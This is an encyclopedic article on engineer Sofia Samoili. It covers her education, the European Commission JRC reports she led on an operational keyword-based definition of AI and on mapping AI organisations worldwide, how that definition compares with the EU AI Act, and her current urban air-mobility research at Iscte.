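# Sofia Samoili: career and work on defining and mapping artificial intelligence

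## Education, posts and present role

Sofia Samoili is an engineer and data researcher, best known as lead author of two European Commission reports, from 2020 and 2021, on how to define artificial intelligence (AI). She trained in surveying and transport engineering in Athens and Lausanne. She then joined the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, where she worked on text analysis and on mapping the organisations active in a given technology. She now works at Iscte, a university in Lisbon, mostly on drones and air taxis in cities.

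Samoili's most cited work is the first of the two definition reports (2020). The October 2026 printout of Iscte's public profile of her, *Sofia Samoili*, lists 439 Google Scholar citations for that report and 64 for its 2021 revision. The web version of the profile, evidently a little older because its other counts are lower, gives her 1,170 Google Scholar citations in total, so the 2020 report accounts for more than a third of them. It also lists 292 citations in Overton, a database that tracks references in policy documents. Six people signed the 2020 report, so these figures measure the reach of the work rather than of Samoili alone. Her next most cited title, *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective* (2018, 214 citations), is a JRC volume with many authors.

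### Athens, Lausanne and Zürich

Both of her earlier degrees come from the National Technical University of Athens. According to Underline's *Sofia Samoili*, a speaker biography on a site that hosts recorded conference talks, she holds a diploma in surveying engineering with a specialisation in transportation and remote sensing (studying the ground from a distance, usually with sensors on aircraft or satellites) and an interdisciplinary master's degree in "Environment and Development". The biography doesn't date either degree. The closest evidence of a date is a master's dissertation that Iscte lists under 2008, on software that detects vehicles in multi-spectral images and laser height measurements. The dissertation fits the diploma's specialisation, since it applies remote sensing to traffic.

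She went on to a doctorate at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. Her start date there is not public either, but her first listed paper with André-Gilles Dumont, one of her two thesis directors, is from 2011 and concerns weather in traffic simulation. The other director, Nikolas Geroliminis, appears among her co-authors from 2013. On the title page of a conference paper, Samoili, Dumont and Geroliminis (2013) listed Dumont under EPFL's Laboratory of Traffic Facilities and Geroliminis under its Urban Transport Systems Laboratory. Her thesis combines her directors' interests, covering how traffic spreads over the lanes of a motorway and when an operator should open an extra one. As a doctoral assistant she also worked on four international and federal research projects, according to Underline.

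She defended her doctoral thesis on 9 October 2015, in the doctoral programme in civil and environmental engineering, according to EPFL's public notice of the event, *Stochastic Modeling of Lane Distribution and Dynamic Control of Managed Lanes* (2015). This is the only event in her education for which the exact date is known.

After Lausanne, Samoili had what Underline calls a project placement at ETH Zürich, modelling how automated and connected vehicles drive. *The impact of autonomous vehicles in highways and freeways* (Samoili and Menendez, 2016), from the Swiss Transport Research Conference at Ascona in May 2016, lists ETH's Institute for Transport Planning and Systems as their address. She was still in Zürich, or at least still signing papers from there, seven months after her defence.

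### The Joint Research Centre and AI Watch

Samoili next joined the JRC, which supplies the Commission with scientific evidence for its policies, as a research fellow in the Digital Economy Unit in Seville. A vacancy notice from about that time, the Joint Research Centre's *FG IV Project officer* (2017), describes its mission as supporting EU policies "with independent evidence throughout the whole policy cycle" and lists sites in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.

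Exact dates for this post are not public. She started between the Zürich paper of May 2016 and her first JRC reports in 2017. EconPapers' *Details about Sofia Samoili*, an author page built on the economics index RePEc, lists 25 JRC reports and working papers under her name: three in 2017, two in 2018, four in 2019, seven in 2020, four in 2021 and five in 2022. The list gives a fair outline of the job, but it does not show when she left, because reports can appear well after the work is finished.

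Samoili's post consisted largely of measuring the digital economy, and defining AI was one strand of it. Eight of the 25 titles belong to PREDICT, a JRC series of statistics on research and development in information and communication technology, and she started on its country factsheets. Four more concern university places and courses in advanced digital skills, and six carry the name AI Watch. The need to measure explains much about the definition she and her colleagues wrote, which was operational, meaning that an analyst can apply it as a procedure to decide what counts as AI.

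AI Watch was the project that published it. The Commission launched AI Watch in December 2018 as a service for following AI in Europe, and the JRC developed it together with the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's digital department. It had four things to monitor, according to the European Commission's *AI Watch*:

- the industrial, technological and research capacity of the European Union in AI
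- the policy initiatives of the member states
- the uptake of AI and its technical development
- its impact

Work on this scale needs an agreed definition of AI. To compare the AI capacity of two countries, an analyst must first decide which firms, patents and research papers to count, and analysts who decide differently will get different rankings. Samoili's definition reports were meant to settle what to count for the project.

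AI Watch ran until 2022. The European Commission still keeps its online dashboards available, but warns that the data has not been updated since 2020. The Commission's list of AI Watch's key outcomes includes three reports, on the use of AI in the public sector, national strategies and investment, but neither definition report, although the first has been cited often. The JRC's work on AI has since broadened, and the Scientific AI Hub has replaced AI Watch. According to the European Commission's *About AI Watch*, the Hub's work covers the deployment of AI in fields such as science, healthcare and public administration, the assessment of its risks and opportunities, and studies and good practice for its trustworthy adoption.

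### The co-authors

Samoili wrote almost everything at the JRC with colleagues, nearly always including Montserrat López Cobo and Giuditta De Prato. They co-wrote a 2017 conference paper on finding emerging topics in a technology, both definition reports, and the studies that map the world's AI organisations using a JRC method called the techno-economic segment. They also worked with her on PREDICT and the digital skills reports.

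Riccardo Righi worked on mapping AI. He and Samoili wrote a paper on complex networks in 2018, and he was first author of the 2020 article in *Telecommunications Policy* that presented the AI map to an academic readership. He was not one of the six people who wrote the 2020 definition report. His CV, on a European Union website, lists an earlier postdoctoral position at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia. It also says that the Commission's 2021 communication on a European approach to AI and Stanford University's 2021 AI Index both cited the group's 2019–20 report on university courses in digital skills, which had Righi as first author and Samoili as a co-author.

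Emilia Gómez, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Blagoj Delipetrev worked with her on the definition. All three co-wrote the 2020 report, the 2021 revision and a paper for a 2020 workshop on evaluating progress in AI, where Samoili gave the recorded talk on the paper. Delipetrev had also co-written the 2018 volume *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective* with De Prato and Samoili. The team that produced the definition therefore included some of the people who counted firms and research papers, as well as colleagues from outside that group. The author lists contain no job titles, and the profiles and publication lists that document her career don't include the posts the six co-authors held at the time. Who managed the work and who wrote which part can't be determined from these sources.

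Samoili's first place in an Iscte author list is weak evidence that she led the work when the list is long. Iscte puts her name first on *China 2.0*, a 2022 JRC report on trade and technology between the EU and China. IDEAS's *Sofia Samoili*, another author page built on RePEc, lists the same report's authors alphabetically, starting with Alves Dias, which would place her far down. Iscte also puts her first in otherwise alphabetical lists for other JRC reports with many authors. The definition reports are different, because the 2020 report does not list its six authors alphabetically and she was the one who presented the work.

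### The present post at Iscte

EconPapers and IDEAS still list the JRC as her workplace, but Iscte lists her as an invited assistant researcher ("Investigadora Auxiliar Convidada").

The Iscte profile is a better guide to her present role than the RePEc entry. Authors are responsible for updating their own RePEc entries, and hers dates from 10 May 2023. The Iscte profile warns that it may be outdated, but its career summary, which quotes a figure from 2024, already describes her JRC work in the past tense (she "developed" algorithms and "contributed" to other projects). More recent evidence also places her at Iscte. The Innovative Air Mobility Competence Centre (IAM-CC) project held its opening meeting in Athens on 18 June 2026, and BRU-Iscte (2026), the university's Business Research Unit, named Samoili and Sofia Kalakou as the two principal investigators leading the Iscte team.

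Innovative air mobility means planned urban services with drones and air taxis. IAM-CC brings together 20 organisations, including the city of Madrid and a Milan hospital, to study whether cities are ready for these services and who would benefit from them. According to Iscte's *IAM-CC*, the project's entry in the university database, the project runs from 1 June 2026 to 30 November 2029 and receives just under €5 million from the European Commission, of which about €301,000 goes to Iscte. The entry lists Samoili as "Co-Investigadora Responsável", or co-principal researcher.

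Samoili has a leading role in Iscte's *A Competence Centre to assess and advance societal readiness*, the first of five projects listed for her. This is a step up from her earlier roles at the university. In the other four projects, she is a researcher without a leading role.

| Project | Subject | Her role | Project dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartVitiNet | Drones in vineyards | Researcher | December 2022 – November 2025 |
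| RefMap | Environmental footprint of aircraft and drones | Researcher | February 2023 – January 2026 |
| ImAFUSA | Public acceptance of urban air services | Researcher | September 2023 – February 2026 |
| Business Modelling Skills for Drone Entrepreneurs | Training for small drone firms | Researcher | December 2025 – November 2027 |
| IAM-CC | Readiness of cities for air mobility | Co-principal researcher | June 2026 – November 2029 |

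Kalakou, an assistant professor at Iscte, is Samoili's regular collaborator there, as López Cobo and De Prato were in Seville. She coordinated Iscte's part of SmartVitiNet and RefMap, and all of ImAFUSA, before she and Samoili took on IAM-CC together. Samoili also has a doctoral student at Iscte, James McLeod, who is writing a thesis on vertiports, the sites where air taxis would take off and land.

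The first row of the table may not show when Samoili came to Lisbon. Iscte lists her as a researcher on SmartVitiNet from 1 December 2022, the day the project began, and its team lists for RefMap and ImAFUSA also include her from each project's first day to its last. These dates could be real, since Iscte records later arrivals for some people (one research assistant on SmartVitiNet starts in November 2023), but they could equally be what the database fills in when nobody enters anything else. If she did start in December 2022, the RePEc entry of May 2023 was either five months out of date or reflects a period when she was working in both places.

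Samoili was at the JRC by 2017 and published there until 2022. By 2025 she was writing with Kalakou's group about a virtual-reality experiment on how many drone flights people will accept overhead. She changed employers sometime between the end of 2022 and 2025, but no public source gives the dates when she left Seville, when her Iscte post began or when it is due to end. The IAM-CC project closes in November 2029, but her contract may not end then.

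## The operational definition of AI

The definition that Samoili and her co-authors wrote had to let AI Watch decide whether each company profile, patent or research paper counted as AI. Official statistics can't be used for this because they sort firms by industry and product, and AI cuts across those categories. Righi, Pineda León and colleagues noted this problem in *AI Watch Index 2021* (2022), a set of indicators that relies on the definition.

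In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), 52 people the European Commission had appointed from universities, industry and civil society, published a descriptive definition of AI. Under the HLEG's definition, an AI system receives a complex goal, perceives its surroundings through data, interprets the data and decides on the best action to reach the goal. This explains what AI is, but an analyst can't tell from a two-line company profile whether the company's product decides anything.

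The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, needs a definition to determine whether a particular product is covered by the law. A mistake can impose duties on a company that it should not have or leave the public without protection. By contrast, a statistician can accept individual mistakes if they are few and don't all skew the results in the same direction. AI Watch mostly needed a procedure that gives the same answer whoever uses it.

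### From 55 documents to a taxonomy

In *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020) began by collecting 55 documents that define AI or divide it into subfields: 29 policy and institutional reports, 23 research publications and 3 market reports. The oldest is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which launched AI as a field, and the newest are from 2019. Of the three market reports, only the one by the data company Statista contains a definition.

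The team found many existing definitions of AI unsatisfactory. Many compare AI with human intelligence, as Marvin Minsky did when he called it the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence in people. Human intelligence is itself hard to define and measure, so these definitions are less precise than they look. Most of them, in the team's words, "propose an ideal target rather than a measurable research concept".

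Four features nevertheless kept coming up:

- perception of the environment, including its real-world complexity
- information processing, meaning the collection and interpretation of data
- decision making, including reasoning and learning, with some autonomy
- the achievement of specific goals

Samoili and colleagues cite only a minority of the 55 documents for each of the four recurring features: 13 for decision making, 11 for perception, 9 for information processing and 8 for goals. The numbers are low partly because several of the documents, including the Japanese, Chinese and Canadian national strategies, contain no definition. Only three sources appear under all four features: the HLEG's definition, the Commission's 2018 AI strategy and a 1998 textbook by Poole, Mackworth and Goebel.

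The team started from the HLEG's definition because it was the most complete, covering interaction and adaptation as well. It also allows for systems that follow symbolic rules and systems that learn a numerical model from data, the two main traditions in AI. The team conceded that the definition was highly technical and recommended shorter ones for other uses. For surveys of businesses, they pointed to the 2018 strategy. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, had based a survey definition on the strategy's wording, naming technologies that managers can recognise without a theory of intelligence, such as text mining and speech recognition.

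The next step was to break the definition down into a taxonomy of domains and subdomains. Five "core" domains correspond to the fundamental goals of AI, and three "transversal" domains concern all the core ones.

| Domain | Subdomains | Sample keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (core) | Knowledge representation; automated reasoning; common-sense reasoning | expert system, fuzzy logic |
| Planning (core) | Planning and scheduling; searching; optimisation | genetic algorithm, constraint satisfaction |
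| Learning (core) | Machine learning | deep learning, clustering |
| Communication (core) | Natural language processing | machine translation, chatbot |
| Perception (core) | Computer vision; audio processing | face recognition, speech synthesis |
| Integration and interaction (transversal) | Multi-agent systems; robotics and automation; connected and automated vehicles | swarm intelligence, industrial robot |
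| Services (transversal) | AI services | machine learning platform, big data |
| Ethics and philosophy (transversal) | AI ethics; philosophy of AI | fairness, artificial general intelligence |

The core domains follow the HLEG's division of the field. The team added the transversal ones because AI Watch also had to cover applications, cloud services and public debate. The team drew on the subject headings of two large AI conferences and of AITopics, a website of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and on a list by the working group that drafted Spain's AI strategy.

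To check the taxonomy, the team ran topic modelling, a statistical method for finding themes in text, on more than 64,000 descriptions of industrial and research activities. It found six themes: machine learning, computer vision, language processing, robotics, connected vehicles and AI services. All six have a place in the taxonomy, and the team treats this as support for it. However, none of them corresponds to reasoning, planning or ethics, which are also in the taxonomy. Samoili and colleagues report that knowledge representation and reasoning, and AI ethics, entered the keyword list only after outside experts had reviewed it. Those parts of the definition therefore depend more on expert judgement than on the text analysis. This is a reasonable choice for a monitoring project, which would otherwise overlook any field too small to form its own theme.

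### Choosing the keywords

The team needed search terms for each subdomain to sort company profiles using the taxonomy. It first searched Scopus, a large database of scientific articles, for papers from 2005, 2009 and 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords. Of the journals that had published these papers, it kept the 137 that specialise in the field. *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* would qualify, for example, but *Physics of Life Reviews* would not, even though it has published some AI papers. The team then took every paper in those journals for the three years, whether or not it used the phrase "artificial intelligence", because a specialist writing about neural networks may never use the name of the wider field.

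The result was 25,600 papers with 57,850 different author keywords. The team took the 300 most frequent keywords from each year and removed the generic ones. Half of the papers come from 2009 (12,706, against 2,907 from 2005 and 9,987 from 2017), but the limit of 300 per year kept 2009 from dominating the list. The team chose years that were spread out to catch new terms, established ones and some that had gone out of use.

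Journals are slow to reflect what companies do, so the team also extracted the most frequent words and short phrases from company descriptions and checked by hand which were relevant. In-house researchers merged synonyms and spelling variants, prioritising terms that appeared in both the scientific and industrial lists. They added the leading terms from the topic model's six themes, and specialists in several branches of AI then reviewed the selection and suggested missing terms. The report's acknowledgements name six experts, including two JRC colleagues and Virginia Dignum, a member of the HLEG.

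The published list has just under 160 terms, about a quarter of them under machine learning. Other teams have set different boundaries for AI. *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (2022) describes a list of 594 terms, collected from Wikipedia and more than 20 online glossaries, that ranges from "machine learning" to single algorithms. The paper notes that every definition of AI implies a different set of terms.

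### Applying the rule

Many of the terms also occur outside AI. "Classification", for example, is a task in both machine learning and librarianship. Samoili and colleagues therefore divided the list into intrinsic and non-intrinsic keywords. An intrinsic keyword, such as "deep learning", "face recognition", "swarm intelligence" or "unsupervised learning", is enough by itself to identify a text as AI. A non-intrinsic keyword, such as "accountability", "classification", "clustering" or "industrial robot", counts only when it appears with a core AI term.

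The three company descriptions in this table are invented.

| Invented description | Keywords it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "We use deep learning to find cracks in photographs of bridges." | deep learning (intrinsic) | Counted |
| "We offer classification of company archives, with full accountability." | classification, accountability (both non-intrinsic) | Not counted |
| "We build industrial robots that weld car doors." | industrial robot (non-intrinsic) | Not counted |

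The first two results are plainly right, but the robot maker is a hard case. If its robots repeat a fixed program, the rule is correct to leave it out. The authors note that mechanical robots don't always use AI. But if the robots find the door with a trained vision system that the company didn't mention, the count misses an AI firm. If the company added the sentence "Our robots use unsupervised learning to spot faulty welds," it would enter the count, even though its robots hadn't changed. Because the rule tests what companies write about themselves, it is easy to apply to a huge number of profiles, but it will miss companies that don't mention their AI and include some that exaggerate it.

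The report's wording suggests that the core terms required beside non-intrinsic terms are the intrinsic ones. If so, a non-intrinsic term can never change whether a text counts, because the intrinsic term is already enough. "Industrial robot" then helps only with classification, by placing the welding firm under robotics as well as machine learning. This fits the advice in the report's conclusions to use the short intrinsic list for finding AI activities and the full list for classifying them. The authors expect the short list to produce few false positives, but they give no measured error rate.

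A search using the 2020 list would miss a company whose profile mentions only large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The list doesn't include "language model", "transformer" or "generative AI". Its nearest terms are "generative model", "natural language generation" and "chatbot", none of which would match "large language model" in an exact-phrase search. A profile that also used the word "chatbot" would match, but it is unclear whether that would be enough to include the company, because the report gives only examples of intrinsic terms and "chatbot" isn't one of them.

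The gap exists because the newest papers behind the list date from 2017. The authors knew their list would go out of date and planned to repeat the procedure at intervals. They revised the report once, in 2021, and AI Watch ended the following year.

### The 2021 edition and the AI Act

The second edition, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, appeared on 29 October 2021 with the same six authors. They again combined a taxonomy with keywords and extended their collection of definitions to 2021. They also described other ways to divide AI, by family of algorithms, by the cognitive ability a system reproduces, by the function it performs, or by the economic sector that uses it. They presented these as complements for other kinds of study and continued to use the taxonomy for AI Watch's own maps.

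The largest change since the first edition was the Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021, which included a legal definition of AI. The authors added that definition to their review but did not adopt it, arguing that AI Watch still needed an operational definition to set the boundaries of the AI landscape.

The wording of the law changed before its adoption. In the final text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. To meet explicit or implicit objectives, it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Like the HLEG's definition, this one describes a system that takes in data and works towards an objective, and it makes adaptation optional. But the HLEG's system is given a goal and chooses an action, whereas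 the Act's may have objectives that nobody stated and may only produce content.

This last difference matters for chatbots and image generators. Fernández Llorca, Emilia Gómez and colleagues, who compared the drafts of the Act, argue that a definition that lists "content" among the outputs already covers generative AI. Gómez also co-wrote both AI Watch reports, but that is not evidence that the AI Watch definition shaped the law. The Act's wording is closer to a 2019 definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which also uses the phrases "machine-based system" and "varying levels of autonomy". Samoili's team had included the OECD definition among its 55 documents.

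On 6 February 2025 the European Commission issued 13 pages of guidance on the final wording, the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines interpret some elements very broadly. "Machine-based" covers quantum computers, and even biological systems if they provide computing capacity. A system can count as autonomous even if a person types in its inputs, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). Other parts are narrower and exclude some machine-learning systems that have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns, according to *A closer look at the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the company Conclusion. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on 'AI' definition under act* (2025) explains.

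The keyword rule and the Act can therefore give different results for the same company. A firm that advertises "unsupervised learning" enters AI Watch's count even if its product is too simple for the Act to cover. The welding-robot maker stays out of the count even if its robots contain a system that the Act covers. Neither result is a mistake by its own standard, because the keyword rule applies to descriptions of activities, while the Act applies to systems.

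The two definitions also need different qualities. Boone, in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, argues that a legal definition should be clear, broad enough for future technology and impossible to change outside the legislative process. The AI Watch list is meant to change whenever the technology does, which is useful in a search tool but would be a serious fault in a law. Breadth also affects them differently. Renda and Engler favour a broad legal definition because it leaves no technique out of scope. They accept that a narrow one would be better if only machine learning with some autonomy posed serious risks, but they don't think that is so. When the list is used to count AI companies, every extra term brings in more companies that have nothing to do with AI.

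### Use and objections

AI Watch used the definition the most. Righi and colleagues, including Samoili, credit the two reports with enabling AI Watch to detect and describe AI activities that official classifications miss. Outside the JRC, *Artificial intelligence in government* (2022), a paper on concepts and standards for public-sector AI, cites the 2021 edition.

*Creation of a Taxonomy for the European AI Ecosystem*, a project of the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, provides a useful test of the AI Watch taxonomy, although it doesn't mention AI Watch's work. It reviewed 35 existing frameworks, nearly all commercial, and judged none good enough. Its main requirements for a rival taxonomy were that the categories should not overlap, should together cover the whole field, and should separate core AI technologies from neighbouring ones such as the internet of things.

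The AI Watch taxonomy does not meet the first requirement, as Samoili and colleagues accept. They describe AI as a field "with fuzzy boundaries" whose subdomains are related and not disjoint. Machine learning, for example, is used in computer vision and language processing, yet researchers treat all three as separate fields with their own conference tracks. This overlap matters little for finding AI companies, since a company that fits two subdomains is still one AI company. It matters more for comparing the size of subdomains, because the same activity can be counted twice. To avoid this in their measure of national specialisation, Righi and colleagues assigned each activity to the one area that fitted it best.

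The requirement to separate core AI from neighbouring fields is harder to meet. Under AI services, the 2020 list includes "internet of things", "virtual reality" and "central processing unit", the ordinary processor in any computer. The two-part rule would exclude a maker of virtual-reality headsets from the count if "virtual reality" is a non-intrinsic term. It very probably is, but the report doesn't publish the full division into intrinsic and non-intrinsic terms. The authors call their process replicable, and another team could repeat the steps but not reproduce the exact count from the report alone.

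### Ethics, safety and Samoili's own views

The definition includes ethics as a subject to monitor. The keywords for AI ethics are "accountability", "explainability", "fairness", "privacy", "safety", "security" and "transparency". Those for the philosophy of AI are "artificial general intelligence" and the terms "strong", "weak" and "narrow" AI. Samoili and colleagues included ethics because public concern and government interest were growing as intelligent systems spread, although they don't regard it as an intrinsic part of AI. They write that AI applications should comply with ethical principles and the law.

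The report doesn't assess how likely any harm from AI is or recommend rules, and its keyword list has no entry for "alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Words like "safety" and "privacy" are too common elsewhere to identify AI work reliably by themselves. Under the keyword rule, a group that studies the safety of AI would probably be counted through another term, such as "deep learning".

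The 2020 report, the abstract of the 2021 edition and the conference listing for Samoili's 2020 talk, *Setting the boundaries of the AI landscape*, contain no personal statement by her on AI risk, alignment or regulation. The report is joint work, and it opens with a notice that its scientific output "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission". Its sentences on ethics are therefore evidence of what the team thought a monitoring project should cover, but not of the opinions of its lead author or the Commission.

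## Mapping the organisations that work on AI

Once Samoili and her colleagues could decide which activities were AI, they could count the organisations that carried them out. Their method, the techno-economic segment (TES), maps everyone active in one technology, what they do and how they are linked. It suits technologies such as AI because official statistics list the organisations working on them under many different industries. A carmaker that develops self-driving cars comes under motor vehicles, a chatbot start-up under software and a university laboratory under education.

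TES was a group effort that grew out of PREDICT, the JRC's statistics on the digital industries. *The AI Techno-Economic Segment Analysis* (De Prato, López Cobo and colleagues, 2019) credits Marc Bogdanowicz with the initial concept. The team first tried the method on photonics, the technology of light, in a 2018 paper with Samoili as first author. EconPapers lists a 2019 report that applies the method to Earth observation.

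*The AI techno-economic complex System* (Righi, Samoili and colleagues, 2020), published in *Telecommunications Policy*, is the main journal account of the AI map. Righi and Samoili contributed equally, according to a note on the first page, and Samoili was the corresponding author.

### Agents and artifacts

The article uses a model called agent-artifact space, which Lane and Maxfield developed for studying new technologies. Agents are firms, research institutes and government bodies. They are unrelated to AI agents, and the later JRC reports call them "players". Artifacts are the things they work on, such as a learning algorithm or a speech recogniser. In this model technology changes mainly because agents interact, so the team had to identify the agents and also find out what they were developing and with whom.

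No register lists artifacts, so the team relied on written traces of three activities: descriptions of what companies sell, patent applications and research papers.

This method defines an agent as an organisation in a particular city, so a firm that appears in both Munich and Paris counts as two agents. This lets the team map regions and cities as well as countries, but it gives more weight to firms in more cities, regardless of their size. A company with 5,000 engineers on one campus counts once, while a company with ten people in each of three cities can count three times.

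### Collecting the records

The team took some sources whole because they covered only AI. It searched general databases with 15 terms, including "machine learning", "robotics", "chatbot" and "swarm intelligence". The list is much shorter than the one in the 2020 definition report. For their 2019 version of the map, De Prato and colleagues name sources including the start-up database Crunchbase, the company database Orbis and the European Patent Office's database PATSTAT. The team took research papers only from ten leading AI conferences, on the grounds that AI researchers increasingly prefer conferences to journals.

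The search covered 2009 to 2018, and the data needed a lot of cleaning. Only 60% of the agents had a complete location. The team worked out other locations from names or online searches, assigned 3% of agents to a city by probability and dropped the 11% it couldn't place. It then merged duplicates. There were still 3,312 agents with no clear organisation type, and the team classed them all as firms, so about one in eight of the firms in the final count was classified that way by default.

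| Activity | Records | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Selling AI goods and services | 16,731 | 16,731 |
| Patent applications | 29,247 | 10,873 |
| Conference papers | 4,719 | 1,856 |
| Total, counting each agent once | 50,697 | 29,094 |

The last column adds up to 29,460, only 366 more than the total, so hardly any agent appears under more than one activity. The authors expected a small overlap, partly because a company's laboratory and its sales office are often in different cities. The small overlap also means that each type of source covers an almost separate set of agents, so leaving one out would change the map considerably.

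### Sorting the records by topic

The team then sorted the records into subdomains of AI with a topic-modelling algorithm called Latent Dirichlet Allocation, which finds words that tend to occur in the same texts. If "brake", "lane" and "vehicle" often appear together, and so do "face", "pixel" and "image", the algorithm makes each group of words a topic without using their meanings. It then describes each text as a mixture of topics. A patent for a car camera that recognises pedestrians might be 70% vehicles, 29% images and 1% speech. Since the team knows who filed each patent and where, it can add up these mixtures into a profile for each country.

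The algorithm does not determine the number of topics, so the team ran it with every number from three to ten and read the 50 most frequent words in each topic. The results made sense for three to six topics. The team chose six because 24 of the 55 documents in its literature review described matching subdomains. An in-house AI expert checked the topic names. The team calls the procedure "non-heuristic and objective", which is too strong, since people chose the number of topics and named them.

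This also matters for the definition report, which uses a six-theme topic model as support for its taxonomy. If the team chose the number of themes there in the same way, the model and the taxonomy agree partly because the number six and the taxonomy both draw on the same kind of literature review.

| Subdomain | Largest share of activities, 2009–2018 | Position of the EU (with the UK) |
|---|---|---|
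| Speech and language processing | US and China, almost 30% each | Behind South Korea |
| Face and image recognition | China, two thirds | Behind the US and South Korea |
| Connected and automated vehicles | China, more than half | About half the US number |
| Automation and robotics | US | Second, with 25% |
| Theoretical methods | China, about half | Behind China |
| Platform and software services | US, 43% | Second, with about a quarter |

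### The map in 2018

The United States had 30.0% of the 29,094 agents, China 25.5% and the EU, which then included the United Kingdom, 18.7%. India came next with 4.3%. Canada and South Korea had the most agents relative to the size of their economies. Nine in ten agents worldwide were firms. Only 215 were government bodies, and 87% of those were Chinese.

To study collaboration, the team used only patents and conference papers. It linked any two agents that shared a patent or paper, assuming that everyone on a joint project works directly with everyone else. A paper from five institutes therefore creates ten links, compared with one for a patent from two firms. The team then merged the agents in each of 13 areas of the world, counting the EU as a single area.

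The EU and the US had the strongest connection of any two areas, and it made up almost half of the EU's outside collaborations. Chinese agents worked mostly with each other. In nearly every year, EU agents had more partners outside the EU than inside it.

The team also measured how far each area served as a bridge between others, using a statistic called betweenness centrality. For an area *v* it is

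$$BC(v)=\sum_{s\neq t\neq v}\frac{\sigma_{s,t}(v)}{\sigma_{s,t}}$$

where $\sigma_{s,t}$ is the number of shortest routes through the network between areas *s* and *t*, and $\sigma_{s,t}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through *v*. If two shortest routes join India and Canada and one runs through the US, that pair adds one half to the US score. The team's version favours routes between areas that collaborate a lot.

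The EU held the most central position in 2011, and the US held it fairly steadily from 2012 to 2017. China's centrality score fluctuated. Because the network has only 13 points, a few joint patents may be enough to change a score, so the yearly changes are less reliable than the broad pattern.

### Later reports

Samoili was also first author of a separate Joint Research Centre (JRC) report on the same decade, *TES analysis of AI Worldwide Ecosystem in 2009–2018* (2020). The next version of the map covered the years to 2020 and divided AI into nine areas instead of six. *EU in the global Artificial Intelligence landscape*, a JRC policy brief of November 2021 with Samoili as third author, counted about 44,600 agents, 13% of them in the EU.

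The EU's share of agents fell from 18.7% to 13%, but the later figure excludes the UK, which had left the EU. Including the UK's 3,178 agents brings the share to about 20%.

The brief also measures specialisation by comparing a region's mix of activities with the world's. Autonomous robotics made up 7.4% of the EU's AI activities and 2.1% of the world's, a ratio of 3.5, so the EU was strongly specialised in it. The ratio shows where a region concentrates its work, so a small country can score highly with very little activity.

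Righi, Papazoglou and colleagues looked more closely at this field in *AI for enhancing Robotics* (2022), again with Samoili as third author. They searched the AI map for robotics and divided what they found into industry, technological support, and research and innovation. They counted suppliers of AI for robots and left out robots that don't use AI. Most earlier studies had counted the robots in use.

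The map also supplied part of the AI Watch Index, a set of 22 indicators of how the EU compares in AI. *AI Watch Index* (López-Cobo, Righi, Samoili and colleagues, 2021) set out the design, and a 2022 edition, on which Samoili was sixth of seven authors, gave the results. The index also covered things that a map of organisations can't show, such as investment, technical standards and the diversity of researchers at conferences.

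Three of the indicators come from the team's studies of university courses in digital skills, which count degree programmes and student places instead of organisations. In the 2020–21 academic year, Germany had the most places on master's programmes with AI content, 83,700. The studies found no bachelor's places with AI content in Slovenia, Luxembourg, Croatia or Bulgaria, but they cover only programmes taught at least partly in English, so they would have missed a course taught only in Bulgarian. The team examined the effect of language and judged it limited but not negligible.

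### What the counts measure

The search misses companies that use AI without making it central to their business. The article gives the car industry as an example. Carmakers rarely mention AI when they describe themselves, so they enter the map only if they file an AI patent or publish at one of the ten conferences. The search can also include organisations that don't work on AI, since "robotics" is one of the 15 terms and not every robot uses AI. The article's main text gives no error rate for either problem.

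Other researchers share this concern about keyword searches in general. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents worldwide, warns that such searches risk many false positives because terms are ambiguous and keep changing. Searching by official patent classes can instead miss relevant patents, because the classes lag behind new technology. The study therefore uses a dataset that combines both methods.

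The JRC team assigns a patent to the location of the organisation that applied for it. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (Leusin, Jindra and Hain, 2021) uses the inventors' location instead, because ownership shows who holds the rights, not where the knowledge arose. If a company's Californian head office applies for a patent on an invention by its engineers in Dublin, the first method credits the US and the second credits Ireland.

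The choice of sources matters even more for the ranking of China and the EU. The 2021 brief found more than 5,000 EU firms with AI as their main business and no AI patents, against 1,700 in China. Based on company descriptions alone, the EU therefore had about three times as many firms as China. Adding patents brought in some 8,000 Chinese firms from other industries, and the overall count was 11,381 agents for China and 5,932 for the EU. This count excluded another 5,402 EU organisations that appeared only in Commission-funded research projects. Including them would have raised the EU total to 11,334, almost level with China.

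The team reasonably left those projects out of the world ranking, because it had no comparable data on public funding elsewhere. In *AI Watch Index 2021*, Righi and colleagues also acknowledge that government subsidies and lower quality standards had inflated the number of Chinese patents. They add that reliable information on companies in China is hard to collect, which could make the country's AI services look smaller than they were. The first problem would raise the Chinese figure and the second would lower it, both by unknown amounts. The order of the US, China and the EU therefore depends on this particular mix of sources, although the great size of the US sector shows up in most of them.

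Even a perfect count of organisations would not measure what they can do. A start-up with one patent counts as much as a company that leads the field, if each is in a single city. The 2020 article acknowledges that it does not weight agents by size, and lists revenue, capital and the links between branches of multinationals as planned additions. The map does not measure computing power or the quality of anyone's AI systems.

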